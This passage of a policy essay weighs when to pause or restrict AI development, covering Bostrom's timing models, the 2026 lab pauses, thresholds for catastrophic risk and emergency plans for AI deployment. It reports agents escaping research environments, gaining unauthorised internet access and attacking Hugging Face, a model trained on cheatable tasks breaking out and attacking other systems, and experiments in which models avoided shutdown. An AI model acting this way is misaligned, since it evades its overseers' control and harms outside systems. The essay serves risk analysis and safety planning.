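| 10% | 0.7 years | 11 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 4.3 years |
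| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.8 years |

The longest delays are justified when safety improves at a moderate rate. If it improves very slowly, waiting achieves too little to be worth the deaths in the meantime, and if it improves very fast, a short delay is enough.

Bostrom uses a constant 2.5% annual death rate because it gives people 40 more years on average. But only about 0.76% of the world's population, or 62 million people, die each year. Most people die old, so the constant rate overstates deaths in the first years of a delay and makes waiting look worse than it is. The 11 years in the last column is somewhat too long, since the death rate of people alive today will rise as they age, but the correction still lengthens the wait from a few months to several years. The correction matters less in Bostrom's later models, where people care 3% less about each further year into the future. In those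 models, even a collapse in the death rate lengthens the best pause only modestly.

The economist Charles Jones asked a related question in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024): if AI makes everyone richer but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction, how long should society run it before stopping? In Bostrom's summary, the answer is highly sensitive to how fast extra income loses its value as people get richer. A simplified version shows why. Let g be the growth that AI adds each year, δ the yearly risk of extinction, and v the value of a year of life measured in years of income. Running AI for another year is worthwhile as long as

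g > δ × v

Suppose AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year (g) and carries a 1% annual risk of extinction (δ), and that a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption today (v). Society should stop using AI when v reaches 10. If every doubling of income is worth as much to people as the last, that takes 40 years, and the accumulated risk of extinction by then is about one in three. If each doubling is worth half as much as the one before, it takes four and a half years, and the accumulated risk is about 4%.

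Jones also found that people should tolerate far more risk if AI lengthens their lives as well as raising their incomes. Much of the disagreement over delay therefore comes from different expectations about whether AI will only make people richer or also stop them from dying of old age.

Bostrom thinks the best time to pause is after developers can build the dangerous system but before they deploy it widely, because researchers can then test the system itself. He expects safety progress to be very fast in the first weeks or months, fast for about another year, and much slower after that. His advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In his models the danger comes at launch, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did so from an internal test. If a system can do serious harm during testing, the pause has to start earlier, or the testing has to be much better contained.

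*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* counts only the interests of people alive now. A preface to the online version explains that Bostrom set aside the aim of minimising the risk to humanity's whole future. Adopting that aim would make L far larger. Haggstrom reads the paper as a case for speeding up AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says his analysis does not on its own support any particular policy.

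### What the pauses of 2026 stopped

OpenAI's first pause began on 20 July as an emergency measure. After discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company shut down the container service it used for training, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. It also stopped its research clusters from running frontier models that could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It restored a more limited way to run code fairly quickly, then checked each kind of work before letting it resume.

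OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good results. On 18 August the largest planned run was still on hold, while smaller runs continued. OpenAI wrote in its policy newsletter that this was "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products".

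Anthropic's pause was also partial. Nolan (2026) reported that the company had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, but according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the pause covered only the higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated tasks a model practises on. Most of this training had resumed by 31 August. Anthropic also stopped outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models until the evaluators had agreed to new precautions.

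An earlier pause at Anthropic may have affected users more directly than the August one. In April the company began moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams paused most new features. By early summer most teams had met the conditions for returning to their usual work. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported these changes together with the August pause, but they came before the incidents that prompted that pause.

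OpenAI again paused training and internal use of its frontier models on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company resumed both on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Customers could presumably keep using the models already released.

Neither company has published what its pauses cost, though OpenAI mentions "great cost and delays to frontier research." It estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, an expense that continues after the pause. A spokesperson said the company would not pass this expense directly on to customers, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. eWeek expects users to wait longer for new models.

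By the arithmetic above, an 11-day delay in the benefits of AI results in about 930,000 deaths, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by about one in 9,000. The real number of deaths was probably smaller, since much of the companies' other work continued and could have made up some of the time.

There is some evidence of what the companies gained. During the September pause, OpenAI had agents try to break out of its research environments, and they found ways to reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, including one in Brotli, a data-compression tool that many websites use, so the pause also protected people outside the company. But METR and Redwood Research, evaluators that had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's systems earlier in the year, had not verified the company's fixes for those weaknesses, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training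 after security overhaul* (2026).

In April Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the environments, including tasks that a model could pass by cheating. To test the effect of such tasks, the company later trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked other organisations' systems, while Anthropic's released models did not behave as badly. This is the nearest thing to a measurement of d, because it suggests that time spent repairing training tasks makes a model less dangerous. The size of the effect is unknown, since Anthropic has not compared models trained before and after the freeze.

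### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Anthropic once promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it did not have adequate safeguards. It dropped the promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

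A company six months ahead of its competitors can stop for three months to make its model safer and still be first. If it has no lead, a rival releases an equally capable model during the pause, perhaps with weaker safeguards. The company then bears all the losses from stopping, while d is close to zero.

Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive because it needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. But he says it is unclear which developer is ahead, and that any lead amounts to a few months. Anthropic's condition may therefore almost never be met, in which case its pledge would have little effect. Every other developer could use the same argument to justify continuing development.

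The company did pause some training in August without claiming a lead over its competitors. Stopping the riskiest tasks for a few weeks slows a company far less than stopping everything until a model is safe, so a company can do it even in a close race. Anthropic now distinguishes this kind of pacing, which it can do alone, from pacing across the industry, which needs government involvement.

### The case for slowing down

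On 28 July 2026 employees of leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement that more than 1,200 of them signed. They asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary, but did not ask for an immediate pause (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that without such groundwork, companies and governments will either fail to coordinate or have to use much worse methods. Europe's airspace closure supports his argument, since aviation authorities had to agree on a safe limit for volcanic ash while thousands of flights were grounded.

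Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". His two reasons were that AI had begun to help build its successors and that Hugging Face had been attacked. He warned that within six to 12 months more capable agents could build lasting networks of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

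Amodei believes that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well. By the simple arithmetic, a two-year delay would have to lower the chance of extinction by about 0.8 of a percentage point to be worthwhile, and the reduction would have to be larger for a lesser catastrophe. Amodei gives no figure, but greatly reducing a risk of even 5% would easily be enough. His slowdown would also give up fewer of AI's benefits than a full halt, because companies would keep training and releasing models while outsiders checked them.

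Amodei proposed three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with the same access as employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, the governments of those countries would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed to the first step. Amodei runs one of the leading companies, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, so a limit that held every developer to the same pace could also protect its position. The company's interest is a reason to let outsiders set and check the limit, but it does not reduce the danger.

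### The case against, and the replies

Most of the objections come from Bostrom. The simplest is that a pause will cause the deaths of people who would otherwise have lived, most of them old, sick or poor. By the arithmetic above, however, a small gain in safety is enough to justify a short delay. The effects also depend on what slows down. Elon Musk said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. That would protect the public from misuse, but users would lose the benefits and the danger of an escape from a laboratory would remain.

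If one AI company pauses, its rivals may not. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a situation in which each company might prefer that all slow down, but does best for itself by carrying on. Outside evaluators help because a company is more willing to slow down if it can see that the others have. However, Amodei says some forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support.

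In September that support was missing. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and China dismissed Amodei's proposal as a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Amodei wants tighter controls on advanced chips so that China cannot take the lead during a slowdown. Those controls make his second step safer for American companies, but they give China a reason to refuse the third.

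If chips and methods keep improving during a halt on training large models, the first ones trained afterwards could be far more powerful than any before, and nobody would have had time to adapt to the stages in between. This risk is serious for a ban lasting many years but small for a pause of weeks, because chips and methods improve little in that time. Companies can also restart in stages, as OpenAI did in August when it did smaller training runs before its largest one.

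The last objection is that enforcing a worldwide halt could itself be dangerous. Bostrom fears that an authority with the power to find hidden data centres and punish those who run them could become tyrannical or turn a temporary halt into a permanent ban. If governments exempt their own security agencies, the most dangerous work moves to the military, where fewer people can question it. Bostrom suggests a more limited pause, in which the United States and China could suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors confirm that their biggest data centres are idle. This would need much less enforcement power than a permanent ban, but it would miss smaller projects and countries outside the agreement.

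Pausing too early is also risky. If nothing bad happens, people may conclude that the pause was pointless and refuse the next one. This is the loss labeled F in the dam example.

In November, Amodei (2026) proposed five principles for an AI law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and listed steps that Anthropic had voluntarily taken towards them. Mowshowitz replied on 2 December in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He reports that Amodei treats the principles as a minimum and opposes a federal law that would broadly override state rules. But Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's practices badly inadequate, and objects that a company racing to build superintelligence to set a good example also pushes its rivals to race.

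## Where the lesson about overreaction fails

People who want to slow AI down often fear a catastrophe far larger than a flood or an ash cloud, and the earlier cases are a poor guide to that kind of danger. In most of them, easily overlooked features of the hazard favoured restraint. The harm had a limit, since the dam could drown at most 900 people. Officials could learn the size of the harm fairly soon, as when the German research jet flew through the ash. The ash thinned and the radioactivity decayed while people waited, and neither reacted to what the authorities did. People could often repair a mistake, because airlines can resume flights and a developer can restore a model. Foot-and-mouth was different because the virus spread while ministers hesitated, which makes the case for the drastic measure harder to dismiss.

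### When the harm has no ceiling

The action threshold is C / (e × H), so it falls as the feared harm grows. Suppose that switching off much of the world's computing would kill a million people, and that an AI system might otherwise kill all 8.2 billion. If the shutdown were certain to work, it would be worthwhile whenever the probability of the AI catastrophe was above 0.012%, or about one in 8,200. Counting people not yet born would lower the threshold further.

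The economist Weitzman (2009) explains in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* why very unlikely outcomes can dominate a calculation. He calls a probability distribution fat-tailed if the chance of a disaster falls more slowly than exponentially as its size increases. The table compares two invented distributions, each with a 1% chance of at least 1,000 deaths. In the thin-tailed distribution, the chance of reaching a given toll falls exponentially as the toll rises, while in the fat-tailed one it falls to a fifth each time the toll rises tenfold.

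| Deaths, at least | Chance, thin tail | Chance × deaths | Chance, fat tail | Chance × deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 1% | 10 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 billion billion | almost 0 | 0.2% | 20 |
| 100,000 | far smaller | almost 0 | 0.04% | 40 |
| 1,000,000 | far smaller | almost 0 | 0.008% | 80 |

With the thin tail, a planner can ignore disasters that kill more than 10,000 people, but with the fat tail the largest disasters matter most and the calculation has no natural cutoff.

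Weitzman argues that the probability of a catastrophe tends to fall only slowly as its severity increases (a "fat tail"), because people can learn little from experience about events outside that experience. From 22 studies he derived a rough 5% chance that the world warms by more than 10°C over about two centuries if governments tighten their policies only gradually, and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. He calls these estimates "unbelievably crude". AI poses the same problem, because the incidents of 2026 provide some evidence of how often agents escape from tests but very little about the chance of irreparable harm.

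The expected loss in Weitzman's model can become infinite, but only if he treats a person's last scrap of consumption as worth an unlimited amount. To get a finite answer, he has to put a value on the survival of civilisation, and the answer then depends heavily on that value.

### When the danger grows during the wait

If a hazard doubles every d days, waiting t days multiplies it by 2^(t/d). Ferguson (2023) estimates in *Second Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson* that Britain's Covid-19 epidemic was doubling every 3.7 to 4.2 days in mid-March 2020. With a doubling time of four days, waiting one week multiplies infections by about 3.4, and waiting two weeks multiplies them by about 11. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that people struggled to picture this growth when the country had reported 590 cases and ten deaths. Four weeks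 of growth at that rate would turn 590 cases into about 75,000.

The UK government advised people to reduce contact with others on 16 March and ordered a lockdown on 23 March. Hallett, who chaired the inquiry, concluded in *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance* that locking down a week earlier would have cut deaths in England's first wave by 48%, or about 23,000. By that estimate, the delay slightly less than doubled the deaths, so the epidemic's growth had probably slowed by then because of the advice and people's own caution.

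Waiting also made the response more harmful, because a larger epidemic takes longer to bring down. According to *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Arnold, Gilthorpe and colleagues, 2022), acting a week earlier could have cut the time in full lockdown from 69 days to 35 and prevented 34,000 deaths, so delay increased both C and the hazard's harm. Hallett lists the damage lockdowns did to childhood, mental health and the diagnosis of other illnesses. She thinks introducing the milder restrictions of 16 March sooner might have made the compulsory lockdown shorter or even unnecessary. In autumn 2020 Scotland avoided a nationwide lockdown by imposing strict local measures quickly.

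The death figures come from models, and critics doubt them. GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* reports that the 23,000 came from Ferguson's team at Imperial College London, and that Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson accuse the inquiry of presenting speculative modelling as fact. In *Was R < 1 before the English lockdowns?*, Wood and Wit (2021) rebuilt an Imperial model in which the trend in transmission could change only on 12 dates, chosen to match government announcements and measures. When they fitted a smooth curve instead, they found that infections were probably already falling some days before the lockdown. They conclude that the model is not a sound basis for estimating deaths under a different lockdown date.

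The 23,000 is therefore a rough estimate at best. But if infections fell before the lockdown, milder measures and voluntary caution had already stopped the growth, which strengthens Hallett's case for using such measures earlier. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* still rejects the criticism that governments were wrong to lock down on 23 March. It says they had clear advice that uncontrolled growth would cause an unacceptable loss of life.

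The rule for waiting can include growth. Let h be the harm that a real hazard still does if responders act at once. Waiting t days to find out whether an alarm is real pays when

(1 − p) × C > p × h × (2^(t/d) − 1)

Suppose there is a 10% chance that an AI system is copying itself across outside computers. A shutdown would cost $1 billion, and acting at once would still leave $100 million of damage if the alarm is real. If the damage doubles every day, responders can wait about six and a half days before delay has a higher expected cost than an immediate shutdown. If it doubles twice a day, they can wait just over three. The Hugging Face attack ended after two days, but OpenAI took nine days to trace it to its own agents, and copies that doubled daily would have multiplied 512-fold in that time.

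An AI system might also react to the measures taken against it. If blocking one account led an agent to hide copies of itself elsewhere, a later shutdown might prevent only 30% of the harm instead of 90%, and the threshold for ordering it would triple. A graduated response usually starts with the narrowest step, which could then be a mistake unless that step also stops the system from spreading.

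### When the evidence comes too late

The Chernobyl reactor exploded early on 26 April 1986, about 3 km from Pripyat, a town of roughly 49,000 people. Officials did not begin evacuating the town until the following afternoon, about 36 hours later, and children played outdoors in the meantime. The first radiation readings at the plant came from instruments that had gone off the scale, and managers reported the top of the scale as if it were the actual level.

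Evacuating Pripyat after the Chernobyl accident was much safer than evacuating the nursing homes of Minamisoma after Fukushima, because most residents were young workers and their families, who could take a bus journey in reasonable safety. Staying was also dangerous. The town had many children, whose thyroids are especially vulnerable to radioactive iodine, and the reactor was burning in the open with no known end to the release. A rule against evacuation based on Fukushima, where evacuating killed more people than radiation did, would have left those children exposed.

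Some of the delay was useful, because officials needed time to bring in buses. But telling people to stay indoors with their windows shut would have had almost no downside and required neither buses nor better measurements.

### When small risks repeat

Small risks from AI releases can add up, as they do for a driver who never wears a seat belt. Suppose a company releases 20 AI models a year, and each release carries a one in 1,000 chance of an irreparable catastrophe. After ten years and 200 releases, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. If five companies do the same, the chance is about 63%.

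Repetition matters less when society survives each loss and can learn from it. Airlines can investigate a crash, correct its cause and go on flying, but an extinction would leave nobody to do the same.

The total also depends on whether the risk per release falls. If each release carried 10% less risk than the one before, the combined risk of all the company's future releases would never exceed 1%. A company that repeatedly accepts a small risk therefore needs evidence that the risk is shrinking.

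### When nobody can repair the mistake

Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that every loss is irreversible in a trivial sense, even a five-year delay in drilling for oil, because nobody can recover lost time. Economists use the word more narrowly for harm that removes choices people may want later. Under uncertainty, it can be worth paying to keep those choices open, much as an investor pays for the right to buy a share later. In environmental ethics, an irreversible loss is different in kind from other losses, such as the extinction of a species. Sunstein adds that this does not make the species infinitely valuable.

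Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer choose to withhold them, as it still could after a delay. Suppose publication would bring $100 million of benefits a year but has a 5% chance of enabling $10 billion of harm. Three months of testing would delay about $25 million of benefits. If the tests had a 50% chance of finding the danger in time, they would prevent $250 million of harm on average, ten times the value of the delayed benefits.

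Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish severe disasters from permanent ones and count three outcomes as existential: human extinction, a collapse from which civilisation can never recover, and a permanent loss of people's influence over their future. People could lose that influence gradually, by handing more and more decisions to AI, without any incident that would prompt an emergency response.

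### Does a large enough danger justify anything?

If H is large enough, p × e × H exceeds C for almost any measure, however destructive. The same reasoning can justify opposite measures. One person could demand a worldwide shutdown because AI might kill everyone, and another could forbid it because the shutdown might start a nuclear war. Any argument that puts an enormous number on only one side of the comparison therefore fails.

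It is weaker against the full formula, which also counts the measure's expected toll (C) and its chance of working (e). The shutdown that would kill a million people had a threshold of one in 8,200 because it was assumed certain to work. With a 1% chance of stopping the system, its threshold would be 1.2%. An electromagnetic pulse with a 1% chance of starting a war that kills a billion people has an expected toll of ten million from that risk alone. Even against extinction, its threshold is 0.12% if it is certain to work and 12% if it has a 1% chance of working.

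Sunstein's work on probability neglect explains much overreaction, but *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006) argues that it makes sense to guard against worst cases when catastrophe is possible. He thinks people sometimes underestimate how much an unlikely catastrophe should count, and that politicians may delay without good reason when a measure costs money now and brings benefits only in the distant future. His last reason is the difference between a risk, whose probability is known, and an uncertainty, whose probability is not.

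These views are compatible, since people can be too afraid of a vivid danger and pay too little attention to one that nobody has seen. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) proposes that regulators who do not know how large or likely an irreversible harm is should pay to keep the option of preventing it later. This principle supports paying for tests, monitoring and time, but gives little support to a destructive measure that will probably fail.

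However, the probabilities themselves are often guesses. Sienicki and Sienicki decline to estimate the probability of extinction and insist that each step towards it needs its own evidence. In one of their pathways, a dangerous AI process has to affect the real world, spread widely, defeat attempts to stop it and cause a civilisation-scale catastrophe. Recovery then has to fail, and the result has to be permanent. If each of these six steps has a 50% chance of following the last, the pathway's probability is 1.6%, far above one in 8,200. At 10% each, it is one in a million. The break-even figure is about 22% per step, so a modest disagreement about each step can reverse the decision. People who multiply low figures may also underestimate the overall probability, because a system that defeats one safeguard is more likely to defeat the next.

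Doing nothing also relies on a guess that p is small. Ferguson complains that in early 2020 the costs of "over-reacting versus under-reacting were never formally assessed". He thinks the government should have prepared responses for a range of severities and narrowed them down as data arrived. Instead, Britain concentrated on a "reasonable worst case", which people regarded as unlikely almost by definition. A government can prepare several responses without first settling the probabilities.

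Drastic measures can do irreversible harm too. Wood and Wit cite an estimate from UNICEF, the UN children's agency, that containment measures led to about 150,000 extra child deaths and 60,000 stillbirths in India, where an official estimate was that the lockdown prevented 80,000 deaths. They also link the economic shock of 2008 to about nine million lost years of life in Britain, compared with three million from a barely controlled epidemic. This comparison is loose, because an uncontrolled epidemic would also have damaged the economy. Still, anyone who argues for a measure because it would prevent irreversible harm has to ask whether the measure itself can be undone. A developer can restore a paused model, but the deaths from cutting a region's power are permanent.

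### Could people simply switch the system off?

The case for acting on a faint warning is strongest if a dangerous AI system will be hard to stop later. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that nobody has shown that it will be. A common argument is that a system with almost any goal can better achieve it by staying on, so the system will resist being shut down. Thorstad replies that a system may have several goals, including respect for what people want, and that a catastrophe would defeat many of them. The argument therefore depends on further assumptions about the system's goals and how it weighs them.

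Experiments provide some evidence that AI models resist shutdown. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. Instructing them to comply reduced this to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Thorstad objects that the test involved no serious harm and that most of the remaining resistance came from one model. He also cites researchers at Google DeepMind who eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by telling them how to shut themselves down.

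The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a theorem that, under six assumptions, a system that expects to do better by continuing to run will prevent someone from pressing its shutdown button. Thorstad answers that the theorem describes a system nobody has asked to stop. A request to stop is evidence that something is going wrong, so a system that gives weight to people's wishes may change its plans, as his dog drops what it is eating when told to.

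Making systems easier to stop can also weaken their performance, a loss Thorstad calls a "safety tax". One method trains a system to have no preference about how long it runs. In a simple game where pressing a button gives it more time to collect coins, such a system presses the button only about half the time, so it tends to collect fewer. Users would get this weaker performance every day, whether or not an emergency ever came.

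Thorstad shows that the case for catastrophic resistance is unproven, but the probability of such resistance may still be too high to ignore. A system can also be hard to stop without resisting, if nobody has noticed the danger or if copies of its weights are already public. But Thorstad's argument does affect when to respond, because people could wait for better evidence if they could still stop a dangerous system at a late stage.

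### A test for sorting AI incidents

Gruetzemacher's severity classes rank the disruption a response would cause. A responder also needs to know whether the hazard's harm has a limit, whether it is growing and whether anyone can undo it.

One can imagine almost any incident leading to disaster, so before calling the harm unbounded, a responder should be able to describe a path to permanent catastrophe, with some evidence for each step. To judge how fast the harm is growing, she needs at least two measurements taken at different times, and she should compare the doubling time with the time she needs to investigate. She also has to ask whether the protective measure can be reversed.

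| Incident | Is the harm bounded? | Is it growing? | Can people undo it? | Suitable first response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An update makes a hosted chatbot flatter its users | yes | no | mostly | restore the previous version |
| Someone gets past a hosted model's safeguards | usually | yes, if the method spreads | not always | pause briefly and test whether weaker models can do the same |
| A developer plans to publish a model that might help make a biological weapon | perhaps not | not before publication | no | delay publication until testing is finished |
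| Agents copy themselves to computers outside their developer's control | unknown | yes | less easily with each copy | stop the spread at once, then investigate |

If the harm is bounded, static and repairable, the responder should demand good evidence before disrupting anyone, as the Fukushima and ash cases suggest. If the harm is growing, she has limited time to get that evidence, even when the harm is bounded. If the harm may be both unbounded and permanent, she should act on a lower probability that it will occur, but only with measures that have a reasonable chance of working.

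The test does not settle cases in which both the hazard and the only effective measure would cause permanent harm, such as when responders can stop a spreading AI system only by cutting a region's power. The responder then has to compare two uncertain estimates of that harm. Before cutting the power, she should find out whether a less destructive step, such as disconnecting the affected data centres from the network, would contain the system long enough to improve the estimates.

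## What an emergency plan for AI should contain

Responders are unlikely to weigh one uncertain harm against another well during an emergency, so planners have to do part of that work beforehand. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) set out a framework for this when there was very little public work on what to do after a dangerous model's release. Its stages, borrowed from computer security, are to prepare, monitor, act, and then recover and learn. Its main idea is that a developer should have several measures between doing nothing and withdrawing a model. The table lists its five classes of measures, with a weakness of each.

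| Class of measure | Example | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict users | block an account, or admit only approved customers | a criminal opens another account or hacks an approved one |
| Limit frequency | cap the requests per hour | one answer may be enough to do the damage |
| Restrict abilities | filter answers, or limit how much text the model can handle at once | the model or its user finds a way round |
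| Restrict uses | ban high-stakes applications | the developer does not know what customers use the model for |
| Shut down | withdraw the model, or cut the power | everyone who depends on it loses it |

The framework in *Deployment Corrections* works only for hosted models. The paper covers little about the harm a response can cause beyond the need to limit it, but later work, including the AI Kill Switch Act, has taken up the same range of measures.

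### A trigger fixed in advance

A trigger is the event that starts the plan. Choosing it in advance makes it harder for a company to talk itself out of a stop that will cost it money. O'Brien, Ee and Williams suggest, as one trigger, evidence that someone has used the model to design a dangerous new pathogen. The developer would then call an emergency meeting, keep only safety-critical customers on the model and move everyone else to an older one.

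A badly chosen trigger can speed up what it is meant to stop. On 1 January 2016 China introduced a stock-market circuit breaker, a rule that halts trading when prices move too far. A 5% move in the main share index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, by Jian, Zhu and colleagues, reports that on 4 January, the first trading day, the index had fallen 5% by 1:12 p.m. and reached the 7% limit less than seven minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January it hit the first limit at 9:42 a.m. and the second at 9:58, about a minute after the pause ended.

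The regulator suspended the rule that night, after four trading days. Its spokesman denied that the breaker was the main reason for the slump, but said that "the negative effect of the mechanism outweighed its positive effect", according to Fortune's *China Suspends Market Circuit Breaker After Stock Rout* (2016).

An investor who expects the market to close sells early, because she may otherwise have to hold falling shares until it reopens. When others do the same, the price falls faster and reaches the limit sooner. Economists call this the magnet effect. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, derived it from a mathematical model and found supporting evidence in American data.

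In China, Jian and colleagues found that sudden price jumps became more likely as the index neared a circuit-breaker limit. In a comparison period that also included a large price movement but had no breaker, distance from the same level made no significant difference. But they found no increase in ordinary volatility, and not every study of the Chinese breaker has found this magnet effect. According to BOFIT's *Chinese stock markets nosedive* (2016), investors were also worried because a six-month ban on share sales by large shareholders was expiring. The breaker probably sped up the falls but did not start them.

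The limits in China's circuit breaker were also too close to ordinary price movements. BOFIT, a research institute of the Bank of Finland, says the rule would have halted trading 20 times in the summer of 2015 alone. Vereckey reports in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that the American breaker tripped once between 1988 and early 2020. Hui Chen, one of the economists behind the model, told her that regulators should base limits on how much prices normally move, and look for direct evidence of disorder instead of relying on price alone.

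A preannounced trigger for restricting AI could cause a similar rush. Suppose a developer announces that it will cut off all software agents after ten serious incidents in a month. After the eighth, customers may hurry to finish their work by giving agents longer tasks and checking them less, which makes the ninth and tenth incidents more likely. Anyone who would lose from the cut-off also has a reason not to report incidents. Customers have less reason to rush if the first restriction is mild, the next is some way off, and they know they will have a substitute for the agents.

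A trigger can also measure the wrong thing. In a hypothetical case in *Deployment Corrections*, the developer automatically cuts off most users once 3% of answers draw complaints. Hostile users could set that off by complaining about good answers. Too many false alarms teach staff to ignore alerts, so *Deployment Corrections* recommends a low threshold for mild measures such as filtering and a high one for shutdown. The action threshold implies the same, because a measure that does less harm is worth taking at a lower probability of the hazard.

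### The narrowest measure that stops the harm

Stopping a single conversation is among the narrowest measures in use. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions in consequential situations, such as when it handles sensitive data or makes destructive changes, and can stop the conversation. OpenAI warns that it can miss problems or flag legitimate work. A mistaken stop usually inconveniences one user, so it makes sense to accept many of them.

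A narrow measure is no use if the harm continues elsewhere. An opinion article in Gulf News gives the example of an agent that has sent a payment instruction to another system. Stopping the agent may not cancel the payment, and does not correct records the agent has changed. The plan therefore needs to list the systems each agent can reach, so that staff can look for unfinished work.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on the security of AI agents on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which agents did things nobody had authorised. Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the NCSC advises organisations to make sure they can always "pull the plug". That may mean cutting an agent's network access and its connection to the model as well as stopping the program.

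The NCSC also recommends giving each agent its own identity and only the permissions it needs. Responders can then more easily revoke one agent's access and leave the rest running. The NCSC warns against relying on prompts alone, and says that agents may find and exploit weaknesses in technical controls. A restriction is therefore weaker if it depends on the model obeying it than if another system enforces it. If the harm is spreading and nobody can undo it, a broader first step is better under the sorting test in the previous section.

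### Who depends on the system, and what they will use instead

A developer cannot tell which measure does the least harm without knowing whom each one would affect and how. O'Brien and colleagues suggest sorting customers into individual subscribers, businesses and safety-critical users, such as companies that make mental-health apps. The developer can then approve a list of safety-critical customers in advance and keep them connected when it cuts off others. This fails if the list is out of date, or if the developer knows who built an app but not which clinics use it. Contracts could require app makers to report any safety-critical use.

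In another of the framework's hypothetical cases, a company cuts off even its approved customers because attackers could hack their accounts to gain access.

People who lose access to the model need a fallback, which could be an older model, ordinary software or a person doing the work by hand. Hospitals have long had to prepare for computer failures. *Parkview Health launches AI-powered backup system for patient records*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes an American hospital group that keeps a separate copy of its patient records, which clinicians can open on a phone when the main system or the hospital network is down. Because the copy is kept elsewhere, one failure is less likely to disable both. But the copy is read-only, so staff need another way to record new treatment.

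*The AI 'kill switch' is becoming a design requirement at health systems* (Bruce, 2026) cites Parkview's Hasan Ahmad and other health technology leaders as saying that hospitals now design an AI tool's kill switch before launching it. UCHealth, in Colorado, reportedly does not let its AI agents order treatment, though the evidence is weak because the source, Awesome Capital (2026), is a blog that appears to have reposted a trade article. The restriction is sensible in any case, because it leaves a hospital fewer actions to trace after stopping the agents. But nurses also need to know what to do once a tool is switched off. A hospital can test whether its staff can manage without the tool by turning it off for a shift, with extra staff on hand.

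An older model is a poor fallback if it has the same fault. For some tasks, it may be safer not to use AI at all than to depend on a fallback, and O'Brien and colleagues give launching nuclear weapons as a possible example. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and other agencies go further, advising organisations to use AI agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

### Notice

Safety-critical customers should hear first, because they need time to switch and have the most to lose. For individual subscribers, O'Brien and colleagues think a public announcement, an email and website updates may be enough.

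A warning helps only if it reaches someone who can act on it. OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution* explains how a business customer can have safety alerts sent to its own systems. Only the account owner can set this up, not an administrator. A hospital whose account belongs to someone in purchasing might never see an alert. The plan should name a person at each critical customer who is on duty at night, and the developer should test the contact details.

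Early notice can also do harm, because it gives a malicious user time to finish. In that case the developer can cut off ordinary accounts without warning while helping critical customers switch.

### Named authority to act
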